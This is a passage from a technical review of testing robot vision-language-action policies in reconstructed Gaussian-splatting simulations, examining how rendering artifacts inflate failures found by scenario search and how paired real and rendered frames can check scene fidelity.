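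To see how much the rendering contributes, Jain and colleagues rendered the same scenes in four ways: with splats, with ray tracing of a textured mesh, without background textures, and without any textures. All four gave reasonably good correlations, and splats gave the best. This doesn't show that image quality hardly matters, because each policy was tested with the same kind of rendering it was trained on. Removing all textures also affects every policy in every frame, whereas a hole or floater appears only at some camera poses and can hurt one policy but not another. The published paper adds splat artifacts to the suspected causes of the remaining gap but doesn't test them separately.

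Image errors do more harm when policies weren't trained on simulated images. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested only policies trained without simulated data. Their robot packs a plush sloth into a small box, threads a rope through a clip, and pushes a T-shaped block to a target. They scanned the workspace with an iPhone, which records colours differently from the robot's cameras. To correct for this, they took five real images with the robot's cameras, rendered the scanned scene from the same positions, and fitted a formula that converts the phone's colours to the robot's.

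They then removed one component of the simulator at a time. One version lacks the colour correction, and another has cruder physics, with a single stiffness for the whole rope or toy and the wrong friction for the block. They also ran two of the tasks in IsaacLab, a general-purpose simulator, after matching its colours to the real scene. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real success rates.

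| Simulator | Toy packing | Rope routing | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| With cruder physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab | – | 0.237 | 0.649 |

Leaving out the colour correction lowered the correlation in all three tasks, though the exact values are uncertain because each correlation comes from a limited number of saved policies with 16 to 27 rollouts each. In block pushing, the splatted scene with the wrong colours did worse than IsaacLab with the right ones, and the colour error made the policy push the block differently. The policies had been trained with random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, but this did not prevent the problem. In toy packing, the cruder physics did more harm than the wrong colours.

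Zhang and colleagues also isolated the physics errors by replaying the commands from real rollouts in the simulator. Of the rollouts that had succeeded on the robot, 19 percent failed on replay in toy packing, 8 percent in rope routing and 21 percent in block pushing. A policy with live images could have corrected some of these deviations, so the physics may cause fewer false failures in a normal test. But perfect images would probably not remove all false failures.

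### One robot cell, built twice

The studies so far each changed one part of a reconstruction. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026) instead built two complete simulated copies of a two-armed robot's workspace from the same video and object photographs. The default copy follows an open-source recipe modelled on PolaRiS, with object sizes estimated by eye and the simulator's standard friction and density. The other, which they call authored, uses measured sizes, estimated masses and friction, more accurate collision shapes for many objects, and a different splatting method.

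Two VLAs, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, attempted five tasks 20 times in each copy. An outside evaluator, Robocurve, ran and graded 200 matching trials on the real robot. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average simulated score differed from the real one by 6.97 points in the authored copy and 17.54 points in the default copy. The 95 percent interval for the difference between these gaps is 5 to 17 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

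A reconstruction can badly mislead a search for policy failures. In a task that required moving a latte cup onto a cutting board, π0.5 scored 3.65 out of 10 on the real robot, 3.75 in the authored copy and 0.25 in the default copy. Someone testing only in the default copy would conclude that the policy can hardly touch the cup.

The authors work for Kaedim, whose software produced the authored copy. Kaedim also paid for the real trials and built the default copy itself, from one photograph per object, whereas PolaRiS uses several. Robocurve controlled the scoring of the real trials, and the team released its data and scenes so other researchers can check the result.

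The bigger problem is that the two copies differ in eight ways: object geometry, texture, size, collision shape, mass, friction, bounciness and the background splat. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better images. In the default copy, for example, the collision shapes fill in the hollows of the bowl and the mug, which could make a stacking task fail even with perfect rendering. In both copies, MolmoAct2 stacked blocks far better than it did on the real robot, perhaps because the simulated arm responds to commands differently.

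An automatic check also rejected six full sets of runs because the simulated camera was at the wrong height. According to Verma and colleagues, this mistake was not visible in the scores.

The default copy had two and a half times the score error of the other, but comparing how they ranked the two policies would not have shown this difference. The real trials put the policies in a clear order for only two of the five tasks, and each copy got one of those orders right and the other wrong.

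### Why the right order can come with the wrong failure rates

Let *R* be a policy's success rate on the robot and *S* its success rate in simulation, and call the difference *L* = *R* − *S* its loss. If policy A is better than policy B on the robot, A stays ahead in simulation as long as

*L*_A − *L*_B < *R*_A − *R*_B

The losses themselves can be huge, as long as they differ by less than the real gap between the policies.

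*SimFoundry* (2026), another system that builds simulated scenes from video, tested three policies on a dish-stacking task. On the real robot, π0 and π0.5 succeeded in every rollout and GR00T N1.6, a VLA from Nvidia, succeeded in 40 percent. In simulation, their success rates were 34, 64 and 0 percent. The MMRV is 0, a perfect score, because the simulation never ranks a worse policy above a better one. The correlation is also high, at 0.88. But π0's success rate was 66 percentage points lower in simulation than on the robot.

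A failure search depends on the failures found in simulation. If a policy fails more often in simulation than on the robot, the excess failures are false, meaning they would not happen on the robot. The last column of the table gives the minimum share of simulated failures that are false. The true share could be higher, because the robot might succeed in some of the situations where the remaining failures occur.

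| Task | Policy | Real failure rate | Simulated failure rate | False failures, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | π0 | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| Stack dishes | π0.5 | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Stack dishes | GR00T N1.6 | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Store marker | π0 | 52% | 96% | 46% |
| Store marker | π0.5 | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Store marker | GR00T N1.6 | 68% | 100% | 32% |

These figures include physics errors as well as image errors, so they don't measure how many failures come from artifacts. They do show that a simulator can get an excellent ranking score even when most or all of the failures it reports are false.

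Simulation can also overestimate how well a policy works. In *SO-101 Bench*, every policy had a higher success rate in simulation than on the robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The paper recommends treating simulated success rates as an upper limit while still trusting the comparisons between policies. No fixed correction to simulated failure rates will work, because the error changes size and direction between simulators and between policies.

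Changing the physics can shift the success rates of all policies without altering how they rank. When Jain and colleagues randomly varied object mass and friction by up to 20 percent and controller settings by up to 10 percent, all policies did worse, but the correlation stayed at 0.76 or higher. They acknowledge much room for improvement in matching absolute performance.

The simulated ranking becomes unreliable when policies perform similarly and an error affects them unequally, as in the tape task. Physics errors can have the same effect. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines faulty contact physics in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark. The original version ranked the model HyVLA first, with 90 successes out of 100 against 89 for the runner-up, although HyVLA came fourth of five on the real robot. After the researchers repaired the physics, the rank correlation between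 simulated and real results rose from 0.40 to 0.97. Even then, the best four models failed in 2 to 6 percent of simulated rollouts but in 20 to 33 percent of real ones, though the two sets of rollouts used different mixes of tasks. A simulator can therefore rank policies almost perfectly and still miss most failures.

Matching the average failure rate wouldn't be enough for a search either, because a search returns individual situations. If a policy fails half the time in both simulation and reality, but the failures are unrelated, simulation and reality will agree on only about half of the situations. In *SO-101 Bench*, 56 to 91 percent of paired episodes had the same outcome, depending on the policy.

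Verma and colleagues recorded the stage at which each trial stopped, for example after lifting an object but before placing it. The authored copy matched the real average score, within statistical error, in nine of ten combinations of task and policy. But its distribution of stopping points differed from the real one by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 48.5 for the default copy. Part of this difference is chance, since each distribution comes from only 20 trials. Even so, a copy can evidently produce about the right score while the robot fails at different points in the task than in the real trials.

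### Which conditions cause the failures

A search also depends on whether the same conditions cause trouble in simulation and in reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests this with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts, using five VLAs, nine tabletop tasks and three simulators, none of which used splatted scenes. The study varied the scene's appearance (blur, contrast and lighting), object positions, instruction wording, and the type of object the robot handles.

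For each policy, the study rates every kind of change from 0 (least harmful to the policy's success rate) to 1 (most harmful). On the real robot, changes in appearance averaged 0.008, so they were almost always the least harmful. Unfamiliar objects were the most harmful, at 1.000, and changes in position came second, at 0.679. The overall pattern was the same in REALM, a simulator built for visual realism, with appearance at 0.000 and unfamiliar objects at 1.000.

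In SIMPLER, which uses green-screening, appearance changes averaged 0.540. A failure search in SIMPLER would turn up many visual weaknesses that the same policies barely showed on the robot. SIMPLER has no test with unfamiliar objects, so its scale differs slightly, but this can't explain so large a gap, because appearance changes were close to harmless for every policy on the robot. In VLA-Arena, the third simulator, changes in object position were the most harmful, and unfamiliar objects did much less damage.

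The rankings were also unreliable under visual changes. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies had a correlation of 1.0 with the real ranking when the wording changed, but 0 when the appearance changed. SIMPLER and REALM reached 0.7 and 0.6 under changed appearance. A simulator that ranks policies well under one kind of change may therefore not do so under another, and the high average correlations in other studies could hide such a gap.

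The study also replaced the banana in one REALM task with five other objects, including a carrot and a hot dog. The policies' success rates changed, but their ranking did not. The paper concludes that the quality of the simulator matters more than small mismatches between objects, although one task is weak evidence for that.

The real-world tests all used five rollouts for each combination of policy, task and change. That gives at most 45 real rollouts per policy for each kind of change, which is enough to separate a harmless change from a severe one but not to rank five similar policies with confidence. The appearance changes were all ones that a real camera can record, so the study has no data on how the policies would react to a black hole or a floating blob in the image.

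## Why does searching for failures turn up artifacts?

A scenario search selects scenes only by their simulated failure rate, and an artifact can raise that rate just as a real weakness in the policy can, so the search finds both. It also finds a larger proportion of artifacts than random testing would, because the scenes with the highest simulated failure rates tend to be the ones where a rendering error happened to raise the rate.

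### What Q-DEG changes, and how it scores a scene

Zhao and colleagues call their search Q-DEG. Most of the 25 numbers that it varies could cause trouble in a reconstructed scene.

| Setting | Numbers | Possible problem in a reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of five objects on the table | 10 | The policy follows an object and takes the wrist camera to a place nobody filmed |
| Camera position and direction | 6 | The camera leaves the supported views |
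| Lamp position | 3 | The light changes on the meshes but not on the splatted room |
| Table colour | 3 | The new colour also tints the shadows baked into the table |
| Colour of reflections | 3 | Highlights change on the meshes only |

Zhao and colleagues ran Q-DEG in LIBERO's hand-built scenes, which have none of these problems, so the following points about reconstructed scenes are inferences from how the method works.

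An optimiser called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) proposes the scenes. It draws eight scenes at a time from a bell-shaped probability distribution over the 25 numbers, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the scenes that scored best. The budget of 3,200 rollouts allows 800 scenes at four rollouts each. If a proposed scene contradicts the instruction, for example by placing the bowl away from the plate it should be next to, a repair program moves the objects back by the smallest possible amount, and Q-DEG subtracts the size of the correction from the scene's score. The repair program keeps the task meaningful, but it doesn't check whether a real camera could record the image.

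A scene's score is the share of its four rollouts that fail, or zero if all four fail. If the policy fails in a scene with probability *p*, the average score is *p* − *p*⁴, because all four rollouts fail with probability *p*⁴ and the score is then 0 instead of 1. The average is highest at *p* = 0.63. A scene where the policy fails 95 percent of the time averages 0.14, less than the 0.20 for a scene where it fails 20 percent of the time.

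This rule removes some artifacts, such as a floater that always hides the target, because every rollout fails and the score is zero. Zhao and colleagues also tried sampling all settings uniformly from their full ranges, which mostly produced scenes too extreme for the policies. Of 800 scenes, the weakest VLA had a mix of failures and successes in none, the next in about 29, and π0.5 in about 179. The rule would probably also remove camera poses far outside the supported views. But an artifact that makes a good policy fail 60 percent of the time scores close to the maximum. In a reconstructed scene, the search would therefore tend to settle near the edge of the supported views, where the image is bad enough to cause some failures but good enough to allow some successes.

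Q-DEG also encourages variety. At the start of each rollout, it records the activations in the VLA's last layer before the actions, which summarise how the model responds to the first image and the instruction. It compresses them to two numbers, which keep about half of the variation, and uses these to place the scene in one cell of a 100 × 100 grid called the archive. Each cell has a threshold that starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards each higher score. CMA-ES receives the scene's score minus this threshold. After ten scenes with a score of 0.75 in one cell, the threshold is 0.49, so CMA-ES receives only 0.26 for another such scene, compared with the full 0.5 for a scene with a score of 0.5 in an empty cell.

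### Eva-VLA and RoboMD

*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) also uses CMA-ES in LIBERO, but runs a separate search for each kind of change. One rotates objects through three angles, another changes a lamp's position, radius and brightness, and a third slides an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, across the tabletop. None moves the camera.

The Eva-VLA score measures how far the policy's actions differ from its actions in the undisturbed scene and adds a large bonus if the task fails. In a reconstructed scene, a floater could therefore raise the score by changing the policy's actions, even if the robot still finished the task.

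Liu and colleagues limit the lamp's radius and brightness to rule out images that are almost entirely white or black. These limits would not be enough in a splatted room, because its baked lighting doesn't respond to any lamp. Rotating objects can also cause artifacts by turning an invented underside towards the camera.

Optimisation found far more failures than random changes. π0.5 failed in 4 percent of undisturbed rollouts, 5 percent with random lamp settings and 12 percent with optimised ones. Optimising instead of randomising raised the failure rate from 12 to 46 percent for pictures on the table and from 35 to 86 percent for rotated objects. Many of these failures occur in a small region of the settings. When Liu and colleagues widened the range of rotations around the worst case tenfold, π0.5's failure rate on one group of tasks fell from 98 to 18 percent. They take this as evidence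 that the policy is vulnerable to specific configurations rather than to change in general. That interpretation is reasonable in LIBERO, but in a reconstructed scene, a floater visible from only a few camera poses would produce the same pattern.

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan et al., 2024) searches for failures without running the policy in each new scene. It first collects rollouts, labels each a success or a failure, and trains a network to map them to points in a 512-dimensional space, where rollouts with the same outcome are close together. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, then searches this space for failures. At each step, it uses the outcome of the nearest labelled rollout.

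Artifacts could enter this method through the labels. If a floater caused one of the labelled failures, the program would treat similar scenes as dangerous. Sagar and colleagues acknowledge that some points in the space match no physically possible scene, and they reduce the reward as the program moves away from the labelled rollouts. This penalty discourages impossible scenes but can't correct a misleading label. A search in a reconstructed scene could sensibly add a similar penalty on the simulated camera's distance from where the photographs were taken. Sagar and colleagues tested RoboMD in a synthetic simulator and on a real arm, so their tests involved no reconstruction errors.

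### How selection inflates the error

Let *T* be a scene's true failure rate, which is how often the policy would fail in the same situation on the real robot. Let *E* be the error that rendering adds, so the simulated failure rate is *F* = *T* + *E*. Assume that *T* is normally distributed across scenes with mean *m* and standard deviation *t*, and that *E* is independent of *T* and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation *e*.

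For a scene with simulated rate *f*, the expected true rate is

*m* + (*f* − *m*) × *t*² / (*t*² + *e*²)

This is the usual formula for predicting one normal variable from another: the covariance of *T* and *F*, which is *t*², divided by the variance of *F*. The rest of the excess over the mean is rendering error, and its expected share is

*e*² / (*t*² + *e*²)

Suppose that the true failure rate has a mean of 20 percent across scenes, that the true rate and the simulation error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the search finds a scene with a simulated failure rate of 60 percent. On average, half of the 40-point excess is error, so the expected true rate is 40 percent. For the true rate to account for all 40 points, it would have to be four standard deviations above its mean. It is about 55 times as likely that the true rate and the error are each two standard deviations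 above their means, which also adds up to 40 points.

| Standard deviation of the error | Share of the excess that is error | Expected true rate of a scene found at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4% | 58% |
| 5 points | 20% | 52% |
| 10 points | 50% | 40% |
| 20 points | 80% | 28% |

The errors in this model average out to zero. Engineers who compared simulated and real failure rates on randomly chosen scenes would find no difference on average and might reasonably trust the simulator. But the scenes a search returned from it would still be much less dangerous than they looked, an effect called regression towards the mean. Physics errors inflate the results in the same way.

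Searching for failures also turns up scenes that score high by luck. If a policy's true failure rate in a scene is 20 percent, it will fail in exactly three of four rollouts about 2.6 percent of the time. Among 800 such scenes, about 20 would get Q-DEG's highest possible score by chance. More rollouts solve this problem, but they don't reduce the rendering error, because the same floater appears in the same place in every rollout.

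The model is crude. With an error of 20 points, the normal curve puts nearly a fifth of the simulated failure rates below zero, which is impossible. Real artifacts probably leave most scenes almost unchanged and ruin a few.

### When the error is larger in some scenes

Suppose instead that nine out of ten scenes keep the camera in supported views, where the error has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the tenth takes it outside them, where the standard deviation is 20. True failure rates are distributed as before in both groups. The simulated failure rate then exceeds 60 percent in about one in 5,800 supported scenes and one in 27 unsupported ones. In a random sample, about 96 percent of the scenes above 60 percent would therefore come from the tenth of scenes where the image is least reliable.

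An adaptive search could concentrate on artifacts even more. Once CMA-ES finds a few high-scoring scenes, it proposes more like them. When Q-DEG stops improving, it picks an occupied cell of the archive and restarts from the worst scene in it. If a hole in the reconstruction caused that scene's score, the next proposals will start around the hole. Q-DEG's rule against total failure limits this effect, but only for the most damaging artifacts.

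Nobody has measured how the rendering error varies across the settings of a single reconstructed scene, so these standard deviations are assumptions. They are similar in size to the gaps that Verma and colleagues measured between simulated and real scores, although those gaps also include physics errors and chance.

The damage experiments by Nishizawa and colleagues also suggest that the same defect can greatly affect one policy and hardly affect another. The smaller ceiling hole in the TX-G2 scene hurt the first tape policy much more than the second. The warped table hurt the second more, cutting its successes from 14 to 5 while the first policy's fell from 15 to 14, though the second policy's drop is only borderline evidence. If policies do differ in this way, a search may find scenes with different artifacts for each one.

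### Where the argument breaks down

Selecting scenes for high failure rates does little harm if the rendering error is small compared with the real differences between scenes. If that error has a standard deviation of 2 points, a scene with a measured failure rate of 60 percent has an expected true rate of 58 percent.

An error that raises the failure rate equally in every scene doesn't change which scenes are worst. If slightly wrong colours add 10 points to every scene's failure rate, a scene measured at 60 percent has a true rate of 50 percent, but it keeps its place in the ranking. Some of the reported failures are false, but the search doesn't target them.

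Engineers can also confine the search to views the photographs cover and leave the lamp where it was during filming. For a fixed camera, limiting its position and direction is enough. Limits on the starting scene don't control where a wrist camera goes, because the policy's actions move it. Engineers would have to compare the camera poses from every rollout with the photographs and look more closely at any rollout that strays from the covered views.

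The assumption that true failure rates and rendering errors are independent is also doubtful. An unusual camera angle can be hard for a policy on the real robot and also hard to reconstruct. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.5, and a search finds a scene that fails 60 percent of the time in simulation. If the true rates and the rendering errors both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the scene's expected true failure rate is still 40 percent. If the standard deviation of the errors is 20 points, the expected true rate is 31 percent, instead of the 28 percent expected under independence. The correlation makes more of the found failures genuine, but the simulated rate still overstates the true one.

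### What anyone has counted

No published study appears to have counted how many of the failures found by scenario search in reconstructed scenes are caused by artifacts. Zhao and colleagues' search didn't use reconstructed scenes, and Nishizawa and colleagues damaged reconstructions but didn't search for failures. In robot navigation, *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) tested the NaVid model in splatted copies of a laboratory, where it succeeded in only 5.8 percent of attempts. The paper gives blur on the floor and in the distance as a suspected cause, but also reports that the model kept turning in circles, which accounts for 70 percent of the failures. It doesn't test how much of the circling the blur caused.

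The closest thing to a count of failures caused by artifacts comes from image classification. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) reconstructed 100 objects as neural radiance fields, using 100 images of each, and searched for camera positions from which a classifier misidentifies the object. The original objects were 3D models, so the researchers could also render them from exactly the same positions. If the classifier is wrong on the reconstruction and right on the original, the reconstruction caused the mistake.

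The search has two versions. The narrow version looks only for the most damaging viewpoints, while the spread version is also rewarded for covering a wide range of them. The table shows how many of the 100 objects the classifier got wrong at the viewpoint each search settled on.

| Camera movement | Classifier | Narrow search: reconstruction / original | Spread search: reconstruction / original |
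|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | ResNet-50 | 60 / 44 | 67 / 46 |
| Shifts only | ViT-B/16 | 55 / 31 | 59 / 32 |
| Turns only | ResNet-50 | 94 / 84 | 96 / 92 |
| Turns only | ViT-B/16 | 87 / 78 | 91 / 85 |
| Both | ResNet-50 | 96 / 87 | 98 / 91 |
| Both | ViT-B/16 | 91 / 77 | 92 / 88 |

The classifiers misclassified the original objects less often than the reconstructions in every row. The reconstruction therefore caused at least 4 to 46 percent of the mistakes, depending on the row and the search. The highest shares occur when the camera can only shift. This fits the selection formula, since a small shift probably has less effect than a turn on how hard an object is to recognise, leaving error to account for more of the excess. Another possible explanation is that moving closer magnifies blur, and the experiment can't separate the two.

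Searching a reconstruction can be useful, since most of the mistakes found in one test also occurred with the real objects. Dong and colleagues photographed eight objects with a phone, ran the search, and filmed each object from near the viewpoint the search had found. The classifier was wrong on 81 to 100 percent of the frames for seven objects and on none for the eighth, an orange.

These results may be too optimistic for robotics. The objects were photographed from many sides, mostly against plain backgrounds, and the tests included no cluttered rooms filmed from only some angles. A classifier also makes a single decision, while a policy's reaction to one bad image changes the next image it sees. Dong and colleagues didn't test random viewpoints on the original objects, so we can't tell whether searching produced a larger share of false mistakes than random testing would.

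A study of a simulated robot arm shows that searching can change the mix of failures. Humeniuk and Reid (2024), in *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators*, compared random tests with an evolutionary search that scored tests higher for errors in the vision model's estimates of box position and orientation. With a suction gripper, random testing found 532 failures, 22 of them in cases where the vision model was accurate. The search found 794 failures, but only 12 with accurate vision. Humeniuk and Reid attribute the shift to this scoring. With a parallel gripper, both methods found few failures and the mix hardly changed. The scenes were synthetic. In a reconstruction, this method would count a failure as a vision failure if a floater had confused the vision model.

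In driving research, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* reports that, on average, only 47 percent of the checked failures found by searching in one simulator recurred in two others. Searching in several simulators at once raised the share to 70 percent. A failure counted as recurring only if it appeared in all five reruns in each of the other simulators. The simulators differ in physics and timing as well as images, so the 53 percent that did not recur does not measure how many were artifacts.

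### What a diversity objective changes

Dong and colleagues expected the spread search to be less vulnerable to reconstruction errors, because one error is unlikely to fool the classifier from many viewpoints. For ResNet-50, the spread version increased the standard deviation of the camera's horizontal angle from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees. The gap between reconstruction and original shrank in all four comparisons where the camera could turn, but grew in both comparisons where it could only shift. Spreading out the search should help most with a small floater that is visible from a few positions, and would do little about a large hole in a ceiling that a wide-angle wrist camera could record from almost anywhere.

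This kind of diversity stays around one central viewpoint. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticises ViewFool because it can't discover diverse viewpoints. Q-DEG's archive is designed to cover many different scenes, but it doesn't require a bad scene's neighbours to be bad too, so a single scene with a few unlucky rollouts can fill a cell. Its objective also counts only the highest failure rate in each cell, so the selection effect operates inside every cell.

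The archive keeps one artifact from dominating the search, because each new scene in the same cell gets less reward. In LIBERO, CMA-ES without the archive tended to cluster around a few configurations. In a reconstructed scene, such a cluster could form around one floater, and an engineer might dismiss all of its failures after a single check. Q-DEG would search elsewhere, but a black hole, a fog of faint Gaussians and a wrongly lit cup may all produce unusual activations and land in different cells. The archive could then hold an example of each, and the engineer would have to check them separately.

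An artifact that appears later in a rollout is harder to separate from genuine failures, because the cell depends only on the policy's response to the first image. A scene in which the wrist camera encounters a floater halfway through the grasp can share a cell with one in which the robot drops the cup for a genuine reason. If the floater scene fails more often, it determines the cell's score.

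## Can images alone show whether a scene can be trusted?

Images alone can only partly show whether a scene can be trusted. A team that has recordings from the robot's own cameras can render the same views from the reconstructed scene and check whether the policy acts the same way on both. This takes no robot time and can test every view the robot has recorded, but a scenario search tends to reach camera poses that no recording covers. Image-quality scores take even less computation. In driving research, they correlated with how differently a detector reacted to rendered images than to real ones, but in a study of robot policies they did not predict which simulated comparisons would be wrong.

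### Comparing actions on real and rendered frames

The check starts from recordings of the robot working in the real scene, such as the demonstrations in the policy's training data. Each frame comes with joint readings, which give the camera pose when combined with the camera's position on the arm. *RoboSnap* (2026) replays recorded trajectories in reconstructed scenes this way, using the camera positions in DROID, a public collection of robot demonstrations.

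For each frame, the team sets the simulated robot to the recorded joint angles, puts the objects where they were in that frame, and renders the camera image. The team then runs the policy on the real image and on the render, with the same instruction and joint readings. Any systematic difference between the actions must come from the image.

The difference also has a random part, because many VLAs return a different action chunk (a batch of movements) each time they run on the same image. To measure the random part, the team can run the policy about 20 times on each image and average the squared distance between pairs of chunks:

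- *D* is the average over pairs with one chunk from the real image and one from the render.
- *N*ᵣ is the average over pairs of chunks from the real image.
- *N*ₛ is the average over pairs of chunks from the render.

The action discrepancy for the frame is

Δ = *D* − ½(*N*ᵣ + *N*ₛ)

The subtracted term is the noise floor, the value *D* would have if the render did not change the policy's behaviour. Apart from sampling error, Δ equals the squared distance between the average chunks on the real image and the render.

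Suppose a chunk describes only the hand's final position, and noise scatters that position with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres along each of the three axes. The squared distance between two chunks from the same image then averages 96 mm², which corresponds to a distance of nearly 10 millimetres. If the render shifts the average position by 10 millimetres, *D* is 196 mm² and Δ is 100 mm², the square of the true shift. An engineer who didn't subtract the noise floor would compute a shift of 14 millimetres for this render and nearly 10 millimetres for a perfect one. With 20 runs per image, Δ for a perfect render still varies around zero by about 4 mm², so a single frame can't reliably reveal a shift of 2 millimetres.

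Real chunks mix distances, rotations and gripper openings, so the team must first put them on a common scale, for example by dividing each number by its standard deviation in the training data.

Comparing averages can also miss a change. Suppose the policy passes an obstacle 5 centimetres to the left in half of its runs on the real image and 5 centimetres to the right in the other half, but always heads straight for the obstacle on the render. The average chunk is the same, so Δ is zero. But the noise levels differ, with *N*ᵣ at 50 cm² and *N*ₛ close to zero, so both are worth reporting alongside Δ.

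Two real photographs of an unchanged scene differ slightly because of sensor noise and flickering lamps. Computing Δ for two consecutive frames from a robot at rest gives a realistic target for a renderer, which can't be expected to match a real image better than another real image does.

Errors in matching frames can look like reconstruction errors. *Physical AI* recommends measuring the delay between sensors as well as comparing their data. If the image from a camera on the robot's hand is 50 milliseconds older than the joint readings and the hand moves at 20 centimetres a second, the render shows the scene from 1 centimetre away from where the camera took the image. Misplaced objects have a similar effect.

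Researchers can also create the pairs in the opposite direction. *A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline for Training and Deployment* (2026) replays a simulated command sequence on the real robot. This gives the same demonstration in simulation and reality, so researchers can measure the difference along the whole trajectory. Replaying takes robot time, and the two recordings can fall out of sync, but it can supply real images for movements that nobody has demonstrated.

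Another option is to compare the policy's internal features. *VLaRL* (2026) reports that simulated and real images can produce different feature distributions inside a VLA even when the task states are similar. But a change in the features may not change the actions, so Δ is closer to what matters for the robot.

### What a small discrepancy leaves open

The paired check is open-loop, meaning that the next image comes from the recording regardless of the policy's actions. In a rollout, the actions affect the next image, so a small error can grow. If each chunk multiplies the error by 1.1, an error of 2 millimetres becomes 35 millimetres after 30 chunks. If each chunk multiplies it by 0.9, less than a tenth of a millimetre remains.

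Whether an error grows depends on the situation. The same Δ may be harmless while the arm crosses open space but cause a failure just before a grasp. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) describes a network trained to predict error growth from the observation. The network was fairly good at identifying the states in which small errors tend to grow, but poor at predicting how fast. Its prediction error was only a tenth to a quarter lower than that of always guessing the median rate, and on one task it was no lower.

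An average over all frames can be misleading, as studies of a related measure show. Developers often compare a policy's actions on recorded frames with the human demonstrator's, hoping that policies with a smaller error succeed more often. Jain and colleagues found little correlation between this error and real-world performance, and *AutoEval* (2025) found a negative correlation. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced the SIMPLER simulator, simulated rollouts predicted real performance much better than the error did.

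Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Critical Interval MSE* why a policy's average error against demonstrations can be a poor guide to its success. Most of a demonstration consists of movements that can vary widely without affecting the result, and these dominate the average. The moments that decide the task, such as closing the gripper around an object, are short and leave little room for error. Across 27 policies in simulation, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.61, where −1 would be perfect. It improved to −0.87 when they counted only the decisive moments and matched the actions to the way the robot would execute them. Among policies that differed only in the amount of training data, ranking them by ordinary error nearly reversed their order by success.

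These studies compare a policy with a human, whereas the paired check compares a policy with itself, so the correlations don't carry over directly. However, the reason some correlations were weak probably applies to the paired check too. A team should report Δ separately for the frames around grasping, insertion and release, because averaging over all frames could hide a large discrepancy there.

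*Let It Be Simple* (2026) gives an extreme case of two policies, one with joint readings and one without, that look alike on recordings but behave differently in rollouts. On recorded demonstrations, the policy without joint readings had errors 0.93 to 1.03 times those of the full policy, but it failed when it controlled the robot. The researchers restarted its failed rollouts from just before the grasp and from the grasp itself. The full policy rescued 94 and 92 percent of them, respectively, and the policy without joint readings rescued about 6 percent. These failures came from a missing input rather than a bad image, but a paired check could miss an image problem in the same way.

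A small Δ can also mean that the policy hardly uses the image. If it relies mostly on joint readings, it will return similar actions for almost any picture. As a control, the team can give the policy a frame from a different moment in the task. If Δ stays small there too, the check can't reveal rendering errors for that policy.

The most serious gap for a scenario search is that many of the poses it finds have no real frame to compare against. In the invented example, recordings of ordinary grasps would not show the unfilmed ceiling, so every pair of real and rendered images could match perfectly and the hole in the reconstruction would go unnoticed.

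The distance from a camera pose to the nearest photograph in the scan can partly substitute for a real image at that pose, and a team can compute it for every frame of a simulated failure. Across the 492 test images of Jia and Appia, image quality fell as this distance grew (r = −0.58), and the correlation within individual scenes averaged −0.66. More complicated predictors did no better. But a correlation of −0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation in quality, and a bad image at a distant pose doesn't prove that the policy would react to it. An engineer with access to the robot could instead move the arm to the suspicious pose and take one photograph to compare with the render, without a rollout.

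### Detectors on rendered streets

The larger published comparisons of paired frames come from driving research. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, reconstructed 111 driving scenes, all in daytime and without heavy rain, as neural radiance fields. They rendered frames left out of the reconstruction and gave the real and rendered versions to four models trained on real images. Three detect road users, and the fourth, MapTRv2, maps lane dividers, crossings and road boundaries.

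Lindström and colleagues scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a model finds more of the labelled objects with fewer false alarms. A detector can get the same mAP on a real image and its render while making different mistakes, such as missing the car on the left in one and the car on the right in the other. So the researchers also measured detection agreement. They treated the detections on the real image as the truth and scored the detections on the render against them, then swapped the roles and averaged the two scores. Each score combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation and speed. Identical detections give an agreement of 100.

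| Model | mAP on real images | mAP on renders | Relative fall | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16% | 71.8 |

PETR and BEVFormer performed almost equally well on real images, but PETR's performance dropped twice as much on the same renders. Performance on real images therefore doesn't show how sensitive a model is to rendering errors, and each robot policy probably needs its own comparison on matched real and rendered images. Most of the drop came from missed objects and false detections, while the estimated position and size of correctly detected objects changed less.

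These are interpolated views, the easy case for a reconstruction. Lindström and colleagues also imitated a lane change by moving the car 1 and 2 metres sideways in 14 scenes. They used detectors they had already adapted to render-like images. BEVFormer's detection agreement fell from 77.4 without a shift to 68.3 at 1 metre and 59.5 at 2 metres. FCOS3D's fell from 61.6 to 42.6 and then 39.7.

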